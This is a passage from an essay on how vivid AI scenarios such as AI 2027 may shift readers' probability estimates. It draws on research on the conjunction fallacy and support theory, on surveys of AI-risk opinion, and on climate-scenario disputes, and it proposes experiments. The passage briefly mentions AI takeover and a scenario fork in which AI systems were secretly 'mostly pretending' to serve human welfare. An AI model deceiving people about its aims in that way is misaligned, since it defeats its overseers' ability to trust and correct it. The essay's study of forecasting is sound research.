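| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The percentages are geometric means. Forecasters rated the diplomatic crisis more than three times as likely when the question also included an invasion, even though the question without the invasion covered that case and every other way the crisis could have started.

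Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that relying on them to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". One reason they gave, which bears directly on middling futures, is that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally likely outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways.

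For example, a story with seven steps, each 90% likely once the previous ones have happened, has a probability of

$$0.9^7 \approx 48\%.$$

A future that can come about by 48 separate routes, each with a 1% chance, is as likely as one with a single route that has a 48% chance. A writer can turn the single-route future into a gripping story in which every step seems natural, but any one story about the other future describes events that almost certainly won't happen. If middling futures depend on many small decisions by companies and legislatures, they have this disadvantage even when the writer is fair and skilful.

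### A formula for lopsided attention

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their view, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If $s(H)$ is the support for a hypothesis and $s(A)$ the support for its alternative, the judged probability of the hypothesis is

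$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}.$$

Describing the particular ways something could happen, called unpacking, tends to make people judge it more likely. People give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing.

To rule out the possibility that people take the items on the list as a hint from the experimenter, Tversky and Koehler used numbers that the experimenter hadn't chosen. They asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

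In an invented example, a reader gives catastrophe a support of 2, a middling future 6 and utopia 2. Dividing each by the total of 10 gives probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The reader then learns of three particular paths to catastrophe and gives each a support of 1.5, so support for catastrophe rises from 2 to 4.5. The total is now 12.5, and the probabilities are 36%, 48% and 16%. The probability of a middling future has fallen by 12 percentage points, although the reader has learned nothing new about that future.

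The result depends on which futures get this treatment. If detailed stories always multiply support by 2.25, as they did for catastrophe here, the possibilities are:

| Futures the reader has seen in detail | Catastrophe | Middling | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Catastrophe and utopia | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Catastrophe and middling | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% |
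| All three | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The third row comes closest to reading the best-known AI scenarios, and it lowers the perceived likelihood of middling futures by 20 points. The last row shows that detail does not distort likelihoods in this model if every future is described in equal detail. Partition dependence is a different bias, since it comes from the number of answers on a form and can occur without any story.

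The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to exactly 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Unpacking a possibility raises its support only if people find the details convincing, and the people Schoemaker asked to explain extreme outcomes sometimes didn't.

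### Political experts, and how well the findings hold up

Knowing a subject well doesn't protect people from these effects. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through scenarios for the future of particular countries. As the experts considered more ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability. By the end, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the flexible, self-critical thinkers Tetlock calls foxes, who forecast better than other experts in the rest of his research. They could see some merit in almost any story, and forgot to lower the probabilities of the other outcomes.

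That finding matters for AI because the people who write and discuss scenarios are often experts who pride themselves on an open mind. An expert can easily correct the error by adding up her probabilities and scaling them down if they total, say, 140%, but scaling won't help if she unpacked only one kind of future.

Some of these results are better supported than others. By 1983, at least half a dozen studies had found that imagining or explaining an event makes it seem more likely. They were not exact repeats of Carroll's experiment, but they used elections, personal events and other material, so the effect doesn't depend on one set-up. Researchers have studied unpacking for decades and found the exceptions already mentioned. No one seems to have directly replicated Tetlock's scenario exercise.

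People commit the conjunction fallacy in many different problems, but psychologists disagree about how fundamental the error is. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results support him. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% did. Asking people to estimate the percentage of men over 55 first reduced the errors from 65% to 31%. Readers of a scenario could similarly judge how likely each step is before they judge the whole.

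Braddock and Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis found that narratives shift beliefs and attitudes in the direction of the story, with correlations of a little under 0.2. Correlations of that size account for only 3% or 4% of the variation between people, so one AI scenario is unlikely to transform most readers' expectations.

### Estimates of AI risk before and after

No published experiment seems to have measured readers of *AI 2027* before and after reading it. The closest studies use talks, short arguments, headlines or excerpts.

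One of the few with a numerical probability is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the survey of a Harvard audience whose starting estimates were so much higher than those of AI researchers. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. A longer conversation followed, in which the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin also raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had known least about the subject moved most:

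| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments. Before the event, familiarity had made little difference to people's estimates, so the event seems to have produced the pattern.

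These figures probably overstate the arguments' effect. The study had no comparison group, respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares is a co-author. Respondents also chose from seven ranges, and moving up by one range could count as 20 points. Even if the figures are accurate, the rise leaves only about 6 points less for middling futures and utopias together, which is small next to the 48-point difference between the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

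AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found an even smaller change. In the main round of this informal poll, 500 Americans estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment, read a short argument and estimated it again. Their estimates rose by about 1.3% on average. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and people found it about as compelling as the real ones. Some of the changes were therefore probably noise, especially among people who answered with a slider and couldn't easily find the same point twice.

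Experts may be even harder to move. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave AI experts one of four texts at random. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future. Another was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. One expert dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

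However, only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes of reading. Field's result rules out a dramatic change in views, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did find a substantial effect. Ninety-seven of the study's 815 participants read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. One excerpt compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, whether safety testing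 works and whether AI's overall effect on society is good or bad.

The other participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, as things that "think", but this made little or no difference to people's views. So the content of the warnings probably mattered more than the colourful language that often comes with them. However, agreeing that people may become unable to switch off advanced AI is different from giving a probability, so a reader can agree more strongly and still think a middling future is by far the most likely.

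### Worry about other harms

Critics of extreme scenarios also fear that stories about extinction draw attention away from job losses, bias and surveillance. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would all read alike.

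Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For "capability", people rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, the harm, so the ratings mixed possibility with probability.

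Reading about existential risk didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

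This is good evidence against the claim that readers stop caring about ordinary harms. It is weaker evidence about how likely they think a middling world is, because people rated each risk on a separate scale. Those ratings can all rise together, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures can't. A reader might worry about job losses as much as before and still think it less likely that the world will survive long enough for them to happen. Government budgets are also limited, so officials may give ordinary harms less attention even if the public is just as worried about them.

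### When a risk feels close but opinions stay put

A story can make a danger feel real without changing people's minds about what to do. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two effects in experiments on cuts to American science funding (1,007 people) and cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how the event would affect their own lives. In the science experiment, for instance, they imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. Others read an expert's story on the same topic. A third group used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

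The table gives the advantage of writing a personal story over each of the alternatives, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, against reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, against reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

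Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of reading an ordinary story. Reading one made the risk feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, but changed policy support by only about −0.06 and 0.13. Most readers of AI scenarios are like that middle group, since they read somebody else's story and don't write their own. These experiments weren't about AI, and a feeling of closeness isn't a probability, but they show that a story can affect one kind of response much more than another.

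People also resist specific predictions. Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, told Americans that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that most of the 2,440 participants didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon concludes that beliefs about automation are "stubborn". But the participants read a short passage with a date in it, and a full narrative might have a greater effect.

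Extinction may be a poor subject for campaigners who want people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. According to a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, existential risk performed worst of all the themes in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Jobs and children are typical subjects of middling scenarios, so writers who want public support for regulation have a practical reason to depict such futures, regardless of how likely they are.

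Stories can also make people pessimistic without making them act. In an experiment on climate change with 1,654 participants, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that people who read narrative messages thought society less likely to deal with the problem successfully. The narratives had no detectable effect on the behaviour the researchers had planned to measure. The paper also reports that people who thought success more likely supported climate action more, and so did people who thought failure more likely. A frightening story could therefore raise support through fear while lowering it by reducing hope. These findings come from exploratory analyses, so other researchers need to test them before anyone relies on them.

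### Correction or distortion

A change in probability after reading a scenario isn't necessarily a mistake. One group of forecasters judged the diplomatic crisis alone, and a different group, whose question also described an invasion of Poland, gave a higher probability. The first group may never have thought of Poland, and if so, their estimate of 0.14% was too low. An invasion and a crisis together can't be more likely than a crisis, but those who read the scenario may still have the better estimate, because they considered a relevant possibility that the others had overlooked.

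Adding the rise in prices also had a smaller effect in Tversky and Kahneman's oil question, and they suggested that people who imagine a large fall in oil consumption think of high prices anyway. The Harvard results fit this, since newcomers moved by 12 points and people who already knew a great deal moved by 3. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' science experiment, writing a personal story made the risk seem closer, compared with reading, by 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and by 0.16 among the rest. But both explanations predict a larger effect on newcomers, who have the most to learn and are also the least able to spot a weak step in a persuasive story.

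Many people don't start out with AI among the dangers they think of. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, asks Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counts them as aware if they list AI, robots or computers. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which describes the method and samples of 300 people, reports that about a quarter were aware. A later post, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, puts the share at about a third. For the other two thirds, a scenario might correct a neglect of extreme outcomes.

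When asked about AI, however, Americans don't neglect the danger. Before they read any argument, participants in the AI Impacts poll gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 11% and a mean of 24%, both higher than the figures from AI researchers in 2023. A story that raises these estimates may move them further from expert opinion. One commenter doubted that people believe these numbers, because the world would look different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If the stated numbers are partly noise, small changes in them mean little.

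Stories may also change how likely readers think events are that the stories don't depict. In a pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China on AI. People who first read about a hypothetical crisis tended to give higher estimates than those who didn't. A simple theory of availability would predict the reverse. Perhaps the crisis convinced them that the two governments would have to act. However, the sample was tiny and far from typical, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.04).

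### Fading effects and self-selected readers

Most of these studies measured opinions right after people had read or heard something. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience at the event, and Field didn't check whether opinions lasted. Some of the effect would probably fade within weeks as readers thought about other things.

Reading scenarios regularly may keep a person's sense of likelihood raised even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose that each story raises a reader's probability of catastrophe by 6 points and that half of any increase disappears within a month. Three months after a single story, less than 1 point remains. But someone who reads a new story every month would settle at 12 points above the starting level just after each story and 6 points above it just before the next. These numbers are invented, and familiarity would probably weaken the effect of later stories,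 but the example shows why an experiment with a single text can't establish the effect of years of reading. Hou and colleagues likewise say that the small effects they found for anthropomorphic language might matter if people encounter it repeatedly.

Readers also choose what they read. A person who spends two hours on *AI 2027* probably worries about AI already, and may have read several similar stories. If a survey found that readers of *AI 2027* thought catastrophe more likely than other people did, the story might have convinced them, or their worry might have led them to it. Only an experiment that assigns texts at random can separate these two explanations. But participants in such an experiment are paid to read, and at home they might have stopped after a page.

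Video reaches a wider audience. A film based on *AI 2027* by the YouTube channel AI in Context had passed 10 million views by March 2026, according to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*. The channel's makers think their viewers are much less selected than readers of the website run by 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind the channel. That would mean more newcomers, whose opinions seem the easiest to change. But the average view of each of the channel's first two videos covered only about a third of its length, so many viewers may have seen the AI company race ahead without reaching either ending.

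### The effect of leaving the middle out

Nobody seems to have tested whether leaving out middling scenarios changes what people expect. The existing experiments compare a frightening text with a neutral one, a hopeful one or none at all. They can show that a frightening text has an effect, but not whether adding a middling story would reduce it.

An AI Impacts poll showed, by accident, that what appears next to an argument for AI risk can reverse its effect. In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their probability of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, and many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In later rounds, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, and probabilities rose slightly on average. This is only indirect evidence about middling scenarios, because they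 aren't counterarguments. Readers might enjoy one without noticing that it is an alternative to the catastrophe they have just read about.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could assign people at random to read two extreme stories, two extreme stories and a middling one, or something unrelated, with the same writers and the same level of detail throughout. Everyone would then divide 100% among catastrophe, a middling future and utopia, and do so again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, when individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about

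$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. If $\sigma$ is 25 points and $\delta$ is 5, that is 392 people per group, or just under 1,200 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nine times as many.

If people who also read the middling story gave middling futures more probability than those who read only the extremes, critics would have evidence that leaving out such stories affects readers' estimates, at least for a while. They would still need to show which group's estimates were more accurate. A middling story could make readers overestimate the chance of a middling future, just as a catastrophe story makes them overestimate the chance of catastrophe, and the group that read something unrelated might have underestimated both.

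## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

An author who fears that a vivid scenario will distort readers' estimates could print its probability next to it. Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to do this. They have mostly published their scenarios without probabilities, and many people came to treat one of the most extreme scenarios as a forecast.

### The dispute of 2001

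In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the next century, without indicating which part of that range was most likely. Its previous report had put the upper end at 3.5 °C. *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001), published in *Nature* that May, argued that combating global warming requires an assessment of how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later wrote that Schneider and others expected readers without probabilities to pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume they were all equally likely. Some high-emission scenarios combined rapid growth in both population and income per person, which seemed less likely than other combinations.

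Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in the same journal that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. In 2002, Grübler and other colleagues argued more fully that emissions late in the century depend on social and economic trends to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. They noted that the report's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of doing so was accepted widely enough to pass review. The worry is that a figure such as 12% would look like a measurement when it was a guess about the choices of people who haven't been born.

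Other researchers made estimates anyway. Reilly and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that warming would be between 1.1 and 4.5 °C. Wigley and Raper, using different methods, put the 90% range at 1.7 to 4.9 °C. The ranges differ, but both exclude the 5.8 °C that had caused the controversy, so even rough probabilities would have told readers something useful. Wigley and Raper also assumed that governments would do nothing to limit warming, so they didn't have to predict climate policy. An AI forecaster could similarly give a probability that holds only if governments don't restrict AI development.

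Dessai and Hulme took a position between the two camps in 2004. They pointed out that any single scenario has a probability close to zero, because the number of possible futures is infinite. But people can judge a scenario more or less likely than another if it stands for a cluster of very similar ones. For AI, this means that the exact events of *AI 2027* have almost no chance of happening, but a forecaster can estimate the probability that AI takes control within a few years of automating AI research.

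### How a worst case became business as usual

RCP8.5 is a scenario in which the world triples its carbon dioxide emissions by 2100 and burns five times as much coal. Researchers published it in 2011, after global emissions had risen 30% in a decade. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that its developers intended it as a worst case. It was at about the 90th percentile of the published "baseline" scenarios, in which governments make no further effort to limit warming. Other baselines had much lower emissions.

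The energy modellers who develop such scenarios and the climate scientists who use them didn't communicate well, and many people began to present RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writing widely described it as "business as usual". Even without a number, that phrase suggests that RCP8.5 is what will happen unless somebody acts. Its percentile among published baselines was a poor safeguard against this mistake, because a percentile of that kind comes from counting scenarios and is not a probability.

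In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They recommended focusing on more plausible scenarios, with about 3 °C of warming, and giving all emissions scenarios best-estimate probabilities.

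Not everyone agreed with the article. On the day it came out, Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, contrasted its 3 °C with the 3 to 5 °C that people usually cited from IPCC projections. The climate scientist Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't consider that a very substantive change. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, objected to using scenario probabilities as a basis for assessing climate risk. For example, a city building a sea wall needs to know what would overwhelm the wall, and it can't learn that from a best estimate.

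High-end scenarios help with such questions. Researchers use them to study tipping points, extreme weather and the limits of adaptation. The world could also become very hot with lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumes, if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Similarly, an AI catastrophe could happen without the fastest possible progress, so a scenario that gets the speed wrong may still describe a real danger.

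### What the new climate scenarios do

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, present seven scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. They call emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "implausible", because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. In their highest scenario, governments roll back those policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that this scenario would warm the world by 3.3 °C by 2100, compared with 4.7 °C for RCP8.5's successor. But WCRP, in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by then.

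The new climate scenarios still have no probabilities, because the methods for estimating them depend on judgements that researchers don't widely share. Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that each scenario have a non-negligible likelihood. They expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, and leave any further assessment of likelihood to later research. They also state that the High scenario isn't business as usual and that the Medium one isn't the "most likely". I suspect many people will treat Medium as the most likely anyway, because of its name and because it extends current policies.

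Climate researchers do give probabilities for what would happen if the world followed a given scenario. For the Medium scenario, for instance, Hausfather gives a central estimate of 2.9 °C of warming by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C, and a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

The old default scenario also distorted people's view of progress. Today's policies lead to about 1.7 °C less warming than RCP8.5's successor, but Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of that to real progress and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely. When the new set of scenarios appeared, President Trump posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Critics of *AI 2027* could similarly cite an ordinary 2027 as proof that its projections were wrong.

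The parallel between climate and AI scenarios is only partial. RCP8.5's developers never considered it the most likely path, whereas the *AI 2027* team thought its scenario was close to the single most likely one. Climate analysts can also compare each year's actual emissions with the scenarios, and climate models convert emissions into degrees of warming, a widely accepted scale.

Some parts of an AI scenario are easy to check. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, and METR's measurements will show who was closest. But no accepted model predicts human welfare from the length of the software tasks AI can complete, and people don't agree on how to measure welfare, so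 a scenario that correctly predicts fast progress in software could still be wrong about everything else.

### Printing the odds

The most direct remedy is to state two probabilities, one for the storyline and one for the class of futures it belongs to. For example, an author might give the exact story less than a 0.1% chance, an AI takeover of some kind 15%, and a middling world 60%. If only the storyline had a probability, readers might conclude that a takeover is as unlikely as the story.

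The *AI 2027* team comes fairly close to attaching probabilities to its scenario. Its members have published their median dates for advanced AI, and Lifland has said how likely he thinks extinction is. But these figures appear in interviews, updates and joint statements, so someone who watches a film of the story may never see them. The members also disagree, which a single number on the cover would hide.

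A more serious objection is that readers may remember the story and forget the number. Suppose that a story alone would leave a reader with a probability $v$ for catastrophe, and that the printed probability is $q$. If she gives the printed number a weight $\lambda$, she ends up at

$$p = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)v.$$

With $v$ at 36% and $q$ at 5%, a weight of one half lowers her estimate to about 20%. A weight of one tenth lowers it only to about 33%, so the label has little effect.

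### Matching the mix of stories to the forecasts

A publisher could instead include middling futures in rough proportion to their probability. If forecasters give middling futures a 68% probability, about seven in ten scenarios would depict one. Readers who treat every scenario as equally likely, as Schneider worries they will, would then be roughly right.

In the Centre for Future Generations' set of scenarios, six of the ten endings are clearly middling and two more might be, which is about this mix. The match is a coincidence, because the think tank chose its scenarios partly as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points".

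Matching the proportion of middling stories to forecasts requires agreement on what counts as middling. On Metaculus, the middling share of the five worlds is 64% if AI-Dystopia is included and 39% if it isn't, so a set of ten would need either six middling stories or four. Small probabilities are a bigger problem. A catastrophe with a 1% chance would get one story in a hundred, so a set of ten would probably leave it out, even though it is the future that most needs preparation. Readers may also choose only the most exciting story, however carefully the publisher has balanced the set.

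### Odds at each fork

Branching stories show readers where futures diverge. The two endings of "Plateau", from the Centre for Future Generations, depend on whether a fictional company's largest training run succeeds. If the run disappoints, "A bright winter" follows. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a group of researchers removes its safeguards, and the wave of hacking in "Decentralised mayhem" begins.

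The think tank gives no odds, but a writer could easily add them. Suppose that the training run has a 30% chance of success, that a rival then has a 70% chance of releasing a similar model, and that somebody then has a 60% chance of removing the safeguards. The chance of reaching the hacking wave by this route is

$$0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 13\%.$$

A reader who gives the training run a 50% chance of success can replace 0.3 with 0.5 and get 21%. The disagreement is then about one event, which is easier to argue about than a whole future.

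Small errors in the probability of each step compound, though. A writer who gives each of six steps a 90% chance when the true figure is 80% will put the whole story at 53% instead of 26%. The number of branches also grows quickly. Ten two-way forks lead to 1,024 endings, and nearly all of them will go unwritten.

Some forks depend on facts that the characters can't see. In both endings of "Take-off", AI systems seem broadly to serve human welfare in 2030. In one ending they continue to do so, and in the other people discover only in 2032 that the systems were mostly pretending. A probability for that fork would reflect how well anyone can judge an AI's real aims, which experts disagree about widely.

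### Leaving the odds to forecasters

Writers who don't want to give probabilities can leave that to forecasters. Metaculus had forecasters assign probabilities to Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel when its scenario of rapid AI progress would come about. The advantage is that writers don't have to judge the likelihood of a story they have spent months writing.

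The forecasters may still find the story persuasive, as Tetlock's political experts did. It would be safer to give them a short definition of the outcome and withhold the story until they have answered.

Defining an outcome precisely enough to give it a probability takes work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which a publisher could print at the front of a story set in that year. But this number covers only the technology,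 and an equally precise definition of utopia would be much harder to write.

### An experiment with readers

An experiment can show whether readers pay attention to probabilities, though not which probabilities are right. Researchers could add a group to the test already outlined, in which some people read two extreme stories and others also read a middling one. The new group would read the extreme stories with probabilities at the beginning and end. Anyone not given the middling story would read an unrelated one of the same length, so that all groups spend the same time reading.

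Participants would also give their probabilities before reading, as well as just afterwards and a month later. Here is one possible result, with invented numbers for the average probability of a middling future:

| What people read | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme stories alone | 60% | 45% | 52% |
| Extreme stories with probabilities | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Extreme stories and a middling one | 60% | 57% | 58% |

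The two remedies might look about equally good just after reading, but a month later people might have forgotten the printed probabilities, so that only the middling story still made a difference. That result would favour mixed sets. If the people who saw probabilities were still at 56% after a month, printing the odds would be the better choice, since it takes far less work than writing another story. Another group could read the same odds at the points where the story branches, to test whether people remember them better there.

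The researchers would also have to decide whose probabilities to print. They could use the two groups from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, whose median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. Half of the people who see probabilities would get the higher figure and half the lower, and all of them would answer a question about that same event. The weight readers give to the printed number is then

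$$\lambda = \frac{\bar p_{\text{high}} - \bar p_{\text{low}}}{20 - 0.12},$$

where $\bar p_{\text{high}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{low}}$ are the two halves' average answers in percent. If those averages were 30% and 24%, the weight would be about 0.3. Both figures are real forecasts, so the researchers wouldn't have to invent anything, though they should show everyone both numbers when the study ends.

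Asking people the question before they read as well as after reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can allow for where each person started. If the before and after answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.7, the 392 people per group needed to detect a five-point difference become about 200, plus enough extra to replace those who don't come back after a month. But people who have already written down a number may stick to it. To measure this effect, researchers could skip the first question for a random quarter of each group and compare their later answers with everyone else's.
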